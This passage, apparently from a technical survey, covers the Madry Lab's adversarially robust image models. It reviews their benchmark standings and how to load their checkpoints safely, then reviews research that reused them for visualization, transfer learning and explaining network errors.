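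For the ℓ2 model on CIFAR-10, the gap is only 0.9 points. The ImageNet gaps are larger, at 5.8 points for the ℓ∞ model and 6.8 for the ℓ2 model, but Croce and Hein used only 1,000 ImageNet images. The ℓ2 model's clean accuracy on that sample was 55.3%, compared with 57.90% in the README, so the images were harder than average and account for part of the 6.8 points. A later test of the ℓ∞ model on 5,000 images found a robust accuracy of 29.22%, which reduces its gap to about four points, with a margin of error of a little over one point.

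These corrections are small compared with others in the field. Of the 49 non-random models that Croce and Hein tested, 13 lost more than ten percentage points, and a few dropped from over 30% to almost zero.

### Where the models stand now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned this kind of testing into a public leaderboard with fixed limits for each dataset. They run AutoAttack on each model themselves and also accept results from stronger attacks. The results for the Madry Lab's models and the top entries are:

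| Track | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2019 ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 2019 ResNet-50 | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| | Best entry | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 2019 ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| | 2020 ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.32% |
| | 2020 ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| | 2020 WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
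| | Best entry | 78.62% | 59.68% |

RobustBench has no track for ℓ2 changes on ImageNet, so most of the 2020 models have no place on it.

The 2020 ResNet-50 has 5.7 points higher robust accuracy than the 2019 one and is also slightly more accurate on unmodified images. Both models use the same architecture, norm and ε, so the difference comes from training. This fits the students' expectation that the 2019 settings left room for improvement. The 2020 version is the better choice for anyone who needs an ℓ∞ ImageNet model from the lab at 4/255.

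The 2019 model ranks 75th of 98 robust entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list. The leader is a much larger network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Size explains only part of its advantage, because a ResNet-18 reaches 52.48% with no extra data and another 18-layer network reaches 58.50% with 100 million synthetic images, though both are smaller than the lab's ResNet-50.

The same list shows that AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The second-placed model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The list gives no such correction for the Madry Lab's model, whose best known robust accuracy is still 49.25%.

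The top of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list has changed little since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) collected RobustBench's entries, and the newest CIFAR-10 models among them dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the team behind the 73.71% model first. Stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

The best ImageNet entry uses a large transformer, a more recent type of network than a ResNet, and has higher clean accuracy than RobustBench's standard ResNet-50, which scores 76.52%. The 2020 result is still typical for a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one for 90 epochs with their own toolkit and got 65.1% clean and 34.9% robust accuracy.

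Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robust models rarely report what an ordinary network of the same kind would score, but the README includes that baseline. By its figures, robust training lowered clean accuracy by 8.2 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model and by 4.4 points for the ℓ2 model at 0.5. Bunzel's study found average drops of 7.9 and 4.0 points for robust models with an exact architecture match. The 2019 ImageNet model at 4/255 lost 13.7 points, compared with an average of 8.5.

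### Fog and other ordinary damage

None of these figures measures a model's accuracy on images affected by bad weather or a poor camera. In the documentation for the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. A standard network gets 74.4% right, the lab's 2019 ℓ∞ model gets 38.8%, and two other robust models get 31.1% and 22.0%. The model at 31.1% has the same architecture as the standard network, so architecture can't explain the gap between those two.

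Croce and colleagues cite an earlier explanation based on spatial frequency. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fine detail, so the network relies more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out. Other kinds of damage, such as random noise, mainly affect fine detail. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training does help on average across all the types of damage in this CIFAR-10 test set.

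That average doesn't carry over directly to ImageNet. On RobustBench's common-corruptions leaderboard, the 2020 WideResNet-50-2 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations scores 36.09%, while a standard ResNet-50 scores 39.48%. A model that will face fog, blur or compression is worth testing on those directly.

### Loading a model today

The lab uploaded the 2020 models to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, on 7 July 2023. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) carries the MIT licence and is the only model collection on the lab's account. The lab distributed the 2019 ImageNet files through Dropbox.

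The file names give ε on two different scales. In `wide_resnet50_2_linf_eps4.0.ckpt`, "4.0" means 4/255, but in `resnet18_l2_eps3.ckpt`, "3" means an ℓ2 length of 3.0 with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attack on the first model at its training strength therefore uses ε = 4/255, not 4.0.

The simplest way to load a model is through RobustBench, if it has the one you need:

```
from robustbench import load_model
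model = load_model(model_name='Salman2020Do_R50',
                   dataset='imagenet', threat_model='Linf')
```

RobustBench uses the name `Engstrom2019Robustness` for three different 2019 models, and the dataset and threat model determine which one it loads. If the automatic download fails, Croce and colleagues recommend installing the latest version from GitHub. All other checkpoints need the Madry Lab's library:

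```
from robustness import datasets, model_utils
data = datasets.ImageNet('/path/to/imagenet')
net, _ = model_utils.make_and_restore_model(
    dataset=data, arch='resnet50',
    resume_path='resnet50_linf_eps8.0.ckpt')
net.eval()
```

The last line switches off behaviour that only belongs in training. Leaving it out can change the predictions.

The lab saved the 2019 checkpoints with PyTorch 1.1.0 and dill 0.2.9, which can cause problems when they are used with newer software. Dill is an extension of pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki gives the example of a ByteDance intern who sabotaged training runs by hiding code in checkpoints.

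For this reason, `torch.load` has by default accepted only plain weights and a short list of other safe objects since PyTorch 2.6. A script that opens an old checkpoint directly may stop with the message "Weights only load failed". PyTorch recommends setting `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole network object. This turns off the protection, so it is suitable only for files from a trusted source. Hugging Face publishes a SHA-256 hash for each of the lab's files, which lets users check that a copy from elsewhere is identical.

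The restricted mode is not a complete safeguard either. Before version 2.10.0, a flaw in it let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code.

A user who expects to load a model often can open the file once and save the weights separately:

```
import dill, torch
ckpt = torch.load('model.pt', pickle_module=dill,
                  weights_only=False, map_location='cpu')
torch.save(ckpt['model'], 'weights.pt')
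```

The new file should then load under the default settings and be smaller than the original. Hugging Face lists the ResNet-18 checkpoint for ℓ∞ 1/255 at 93.6 MB, about twice the size of the weights alone, so the original file probably also stores the optimizer's state.

To move the weights into an ordinary PyTorch network, the user also has to remove any prefixes that the library's wrapper left on the weights' names. The wrapper normalizes its input automatically, but with an ordinary network the user must first subtract the dataset's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

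A quick test on unmodified images will catch most loading mistakes. The 2020 ResNet-50 trained for ℓ∞ 4/255 should classify about 64% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The lab measured 63.86% and RobustBench 64.02%, and differences this small can come from the choice of images or the version of the image-processing software. A result several points lower suggests that the wrong file was loaded, or that normalization is missing or was applied twice.

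## How researchers have used the library and models

Robust models learn different representations from ordinary networks. Researchers have used these models to visualize what a network has learned, adapt networks to new tasks and explain mistakes, which have little to do with defending against adversarial attacks. The Madry Lab's students did the first of this work with their own library, and other groups followed.

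It isn't always clear whether a group used the lab's files. Anyone with enough computing power can train an ImageNet ResNet-50 against ℓ2 changes of up to 3.0, so describing such a model is much weaker evidence of reuse than naming the lab's repository.

### The lab's studies of robust representations

Engstrom and colleagues began with a defect of ordinary networks, which can represent two images almost identically in the layer that feeds the classifier even when the images look unrelated to people. They took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the first until its representation in a standard ResNet-50 nearly matched that of the second. The adjusted photograph still looked like the original.

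They repeated the search on robust ResNet-50s, which they had trained with the library at an ℓ2 ε of 3.0. This time the adjusted photograph resembled the target, even when the search started from noise or the target belonged to a class missing from the training data. Most of the experiments used Restricted ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 92.39% for the robust model and 98.01% for the standard one. The robust model for full ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 57.90%, the same as the ℓ2 model in the README, so it is probably the checkpoint the lab released.

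In one experiment, the students measured the difference by limiting how far the search could move from its starting image and recording how closely it could match the target's representation. With the standard network, the search found a close match within a short distance, but with the robust network, the match stayed poor until the limit was far larger than the 3.0 used in training. Training against small changes had therefore affected the network's behaviour well outside the range of those changes.

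Feature visualization also differed between robust and standard networks. When the students maximized one unit of a robust representation, the same recognizable pattern appeared from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained this pattern. Standard networks produced mostly meaningless textures. The robust models needed none of the constraints that other researchers had added to make such pictures look more natural. Those constraints make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network.

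The students could also blend two photographs x₁ and x₂ by finding the image x that minimizes

‖λ·R(x₁) + (1 − λ)·R(x₂) − R(x)‖₂

where R is the representation and λ runs from 0 to 1. The results changed gradually from one subject to the other, without the double-exposure effect of averaging pixels. Apart from the distance measurement, though, the evidence in this paper consists of pictures, and nobody counted how often viewers recognized what they showed.

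Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same property to make and edit images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They do not name the library, but their method is the library's targeted attack with a very large ε. To generate a picture of a given class, they drew a blurry seed from a normal distribution fitted to that class's photographs, then took 60 PGD steps towards the class. They set ε to 40 for ImageNet.

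They measured the results with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier gives confident and varied labels to the generated images. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are generative adversarial networks trained specifically to produce images.

| Source of images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

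The ImageNet score is probably too high. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the scoring classifier is likely to be overconfident. A second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. BigGAN scored 7.4 and the robust classifier 36.0.

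The gain in super-resolution was small. On Restricted ImageNet images enlarged eightfold, the method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic enlargement, roughly a 5% reduction in squared error. The robust method had the advantage of using the image's class.

The method depends on what the classifier has learned. In one failed experiment, an ℓ∞ model trained to separate horses from zebras seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so it could not turn a zebra into a plausible horse. Santurkar and colleagues gave no scores for a standard classifier run through the same procedure, so their numbers compare the method with its rivals but don't measure how much robustness contributed.

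### Transfer to new image tasks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained the 2020 models for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, which tested whether robust models are a better starting point for new tasks. They might be, if robust representations capture more of what people see. But networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, and robust training lowers that accuracy.

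They tested 12 image datasets in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they kept the pretrained weights and trained only a new final layer. In full fine-tuning, they updated all the weights. These are the fixed-feature accuracies for ResNet-50, with the best of the nine ℓ2 models in the last column:

| Dataset | Standard | ε = 3 | Best robust model (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 94.77% (3) |
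| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 79.43% | 79.43% (3) |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 39.32% | 41.83% (1) |
| Cars | 44.52% | 40.34% | 47.28% (0.5) |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 87.43% | 91.07% (1) |
| Textures (DTD) | 68.14% | 59.59% | 70.21% (0.01) |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.35% | 37.10% | 49.19% (0.1) |
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 65.95% (0.05) |
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 91.27% (0.03) |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 75.42% | 82.51% (0.05) |
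| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.69% | 49.30% | 54.82% (0.01) |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 86.49% | 91.26% (0.1) |

At ε = 3, accuracy rises on three datasets and falls on nine. The last column is more favourable partly because it compares the best of nine robust models with a single standard one. On the bottom six datasets the difference is under one point, which is smaller than the gap between the two CIFAR-10 results that Salman and colleagues give for the standard ResNet-50 (79.61% in one table and 78.16% in another). The gain on textures comes from a model trained at ε = 0.01, which is hardly robust, and the model at 0.03 scores below the standard one. The remaining gains are clear on the two CIFAR datasets and moderate on aircraft, cars and Caltech-101.

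The fixed-feature accuracy of the widest network, WideResNet-50-4, rises from 79.81% for the standard version to 89.90% at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and from 45.45% to 50.72% on Birdsnap. WideResNet-50-2 shows no such jump (81.31% to 80.98% on CIFAR-10 and 47.54% to 47.47% on Birdsnap). Such a small ε is unlikely to matter this much in one network and not at all in the other, so an accidental difference between two training runs seems a more likely cause. This affects some of the paper's main comparisons, which are between the best robust model of any architecture and the best standard one. It also weakens the finding that standard models stop improving as they get wider while robust ones continue to improve.

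Full fine-tuning reduces both the gains and the losses. Salman and colleagues compared the best model of each kind and found that the robust one was significantly more accurate on eight datasets, by 0.5 to 3.0 points, with no clear difference on the other four. Too large an ε also lowers accuracy less. With fixed features, a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 5 is 17.4 points less accurate than the standard one on Birdsnap, but after full fine-tuning it is only 2.3 points less accurate.

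They also used ResNet-50 models as the starting point for detecting and outlining objects. The best robust model worked better than the standard one as a starting point in every task, but in object detection on the COCO dataset, the detection software's published baseline was still 0.07 points higher.

#### Why image scale matters

The CIFAR datasets stand out partly because their images are small. To use an ImageNet model, researchers enlarge them from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224, which turns each pixel into a block of about 7 × 7. Copying a difference into 49 pixels multiplies its ℓ2 length by √49, or 7. A detail with a length of 0.5 grows to about 3.5, so it can still affect the output of a model trained to be insensitive to changes of up to 3.0. Differences between photographs of birds are not amplified this way, and the markings that separate two species may be too faint to affect the same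 model's output.

Salman and colleagues tested this by shrinking the images in every dataset to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The effect reversed on Birdsnap, where accuracy rose from 13.85% with the standard ResNet-50 to 22.98% with the ε = 3 model. The ε = 3 model was more accurate than the standard one on all 12 datasets.

The reversal is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because shrinking and then enlarging an image also blurs it. Blurring removes the fine detail that standard networks use and leaves the broad patterns that robust ones rely on. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy for how fine the distinctions in a dataset are, and say the question needs more work. A model with ε between 1 and 5 is worth trying on small images that have been enlarged. For detailed photographs, a standard model or one with a much smaller ε is a safer starting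 point.

Among models with the same ε, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on other datasets fairly well. Across six architectures trained at ε = 3, it explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after full fine-tuning. It explained only 38% on Flowers, where one small network, MNASNet, reached only 26.98% accuracy.

#### An independent test with the 2019 models

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used one standard and three robust ImageNet models from the library's repository. They cited speed, transparency and reproducibility as reasons for not training their own. They fine-tuned the models on six datasets, with training sets as small as 100 images, for a total of 14,400 runs. They posted their results shortly before the lab posted its own.

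The ℓ2 model beat the standard one on all six datasets, most clearly when there were few training images, and also beat the two ℓ∞ models. Its advantage was largest on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the two datasets least like ImageNet. However, all six datasets contain small images that the researchers had to enlarge, and the lab's own study found robust models strongest under these conditions. The results confirm that finding but don't show whether it holds for detailed photographs.

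Utrera and colleagues also examined which training images most influenced each prediction on CIFAR-10. For the robust model, the most influential image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the standard model. The two models' accuracy differed by only about five percentage points, so accuracy alone can't account for the gap.

Their results appear to conflict with earlier work by Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, who found that a robust ImageNet model transferred worse than a standard one to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues suggest the norm as the reason, because the earlier model was trained against ℓ∞ changes. The norm can't be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues found that all their ℓ∞ models transferred better than standard ones to both datasets.

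### Explaining the mistakes of ordinary networks

Robust features are easier to visualize, so they can be used to describe images, including those that another network misclassifies. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), working with Microsoft Research, used them to build an error-analysis method called Barlow, presented in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. Their feature extractor was an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 ε of 3. This description matches the lab's released models but isn't enough to identify the file used.

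Barlow takes the images of one class and records which ones the network under study misclassifies. It selects the 20 robust features that carry the most information about these errors, then fits a small decision tree that uses them to predict the errors. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of purse images. The error rate was 41.8% among purse images with a low value for a feature that responds to buckles, and this group contained 64% of the errors. An engineer could respond by collecting more pictures of purses without buckles.

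The team also ran a human study, which the lab's 2019 work lacked. Crowd workers gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualizations of robust features. For fewer than 1% of the features, a majority of workers found none of the visual aids useful. The study shows that robust features are usually interpretable, but not how much more interpretable they are than features from standard networks, because the workers saw none of those.

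Singla and colleagues argue that features from a robust network can help explain a standard network's errors even if the standard network doesn't use them, because the features describe the images. That is reasonable for a tool that finds patterns in errors, but the patterns were harder to find for the standard network. The researchers looked for groups of images that had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the class average and contained over 20% of the class's errors. Decision trees with a single split found such a group in 97.7% of classes for the robust network and 59.6% for the standard one. With trees three levels deep, the share was about 90% for both. In a separate trial, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft found the method helpful, but they were analysing the robust network's errors.

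Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, answered the objection more directly by altering images and measuring the effect on standard networks. They again used a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 ε of 3. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they chose the five robust features that contributed most to the prediction and asked crowd workers whether each showed the object itself or was spurious, meaning that it showed a background or a separate object. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.

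The workers judged each feature from five images, and the researchers then extended the label to the 65 images in that class with the highest activation. This step was 95% accurate in a second crowd study. The researchers also used the robust network to locate the feature in each image, so they could add noise to that region alone.

If a standard network relied on the object, adding noise to spurious regions would barely reduce its accuracy. For pictures of drakes, a standard ResNet-50 lost more than 40% accuracy when the noise covered any of the spurious features and less than 5% when it covered any of the bird's features. Across four standard networks, Singla and Feizi found no significant overall difference between the effects of noise on spurious regions and on object regions. They used the robust network only to find candidate regions and measured the drop in accuracy on the standard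 networks. The method can still miss shortcuts that the robust network doesn't represent or that have no specific location in the image.

### Comparisons with human perception

Vision scientists have also taken an interest in robust networks because their features resemble human perception. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) describes experiments in which small image changes computed with robust networks strongly altered which category people saw, while those computed with standard networks did not. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound because a better model of human vision might reveal more changes that have this effect.

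This complicates the lab's explanation for why robust training works. Engstrom and colleagues argued that people ignore small changes, so a network trained to ignore them should learn more human-like features. If people are sensitive to some small changes, the argument holds only for changes below a certain size or in certain directions.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studied a method closely related to representation inversion in both vision and hearing. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a different, natural input. Mądry is a co-author, so the paper extends the lab's own research and is not evidence of outside adoption.

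### Reuse in other software, and how to count it

Some people use the lab's work without installing its library, for example by loading its models through RobustBench. ARES may also have taken its step classes from the library, which has matching ones, but the similarity alone doesn't show which project borrowed from the other. The library is also no longer the only convenient way to train a robust model, since newer toolkits such as EasyRobust are available.

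GitHub activity is the most accessible measure of adoption. Ecosyste.ms recorded 911 stars, 181 forks and 18 watchers in October 2024. A star works like a bookmark, so it indicates interest but not use. A fork is a personal copy of the code, which the owner may have modified heavily or never opened again. Neither number covers people who only downloaded a checkpoint.

Citations track research use more closely, but they miss some of the clearest cases. Utrera and colleagues took all their source models from the repository but credited it in a footnote instead of their reference list, so a citation index would not count their paper. Citations can also overcount use, because a paper may cite the library as background without running it. The two versions of the author list can also split the count.

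Package download counts include repeated and automated installations, and omit anyone who copied the code from GitHub. Counts of dependent repositories include projects that declare the package as a requirement, but omit those that copied a few files or loaded a model through RobustBench. A better way to check whether a particular paper used the library or models is to look for the name of the repository or checkpoint in its methods section, footnotes and code.
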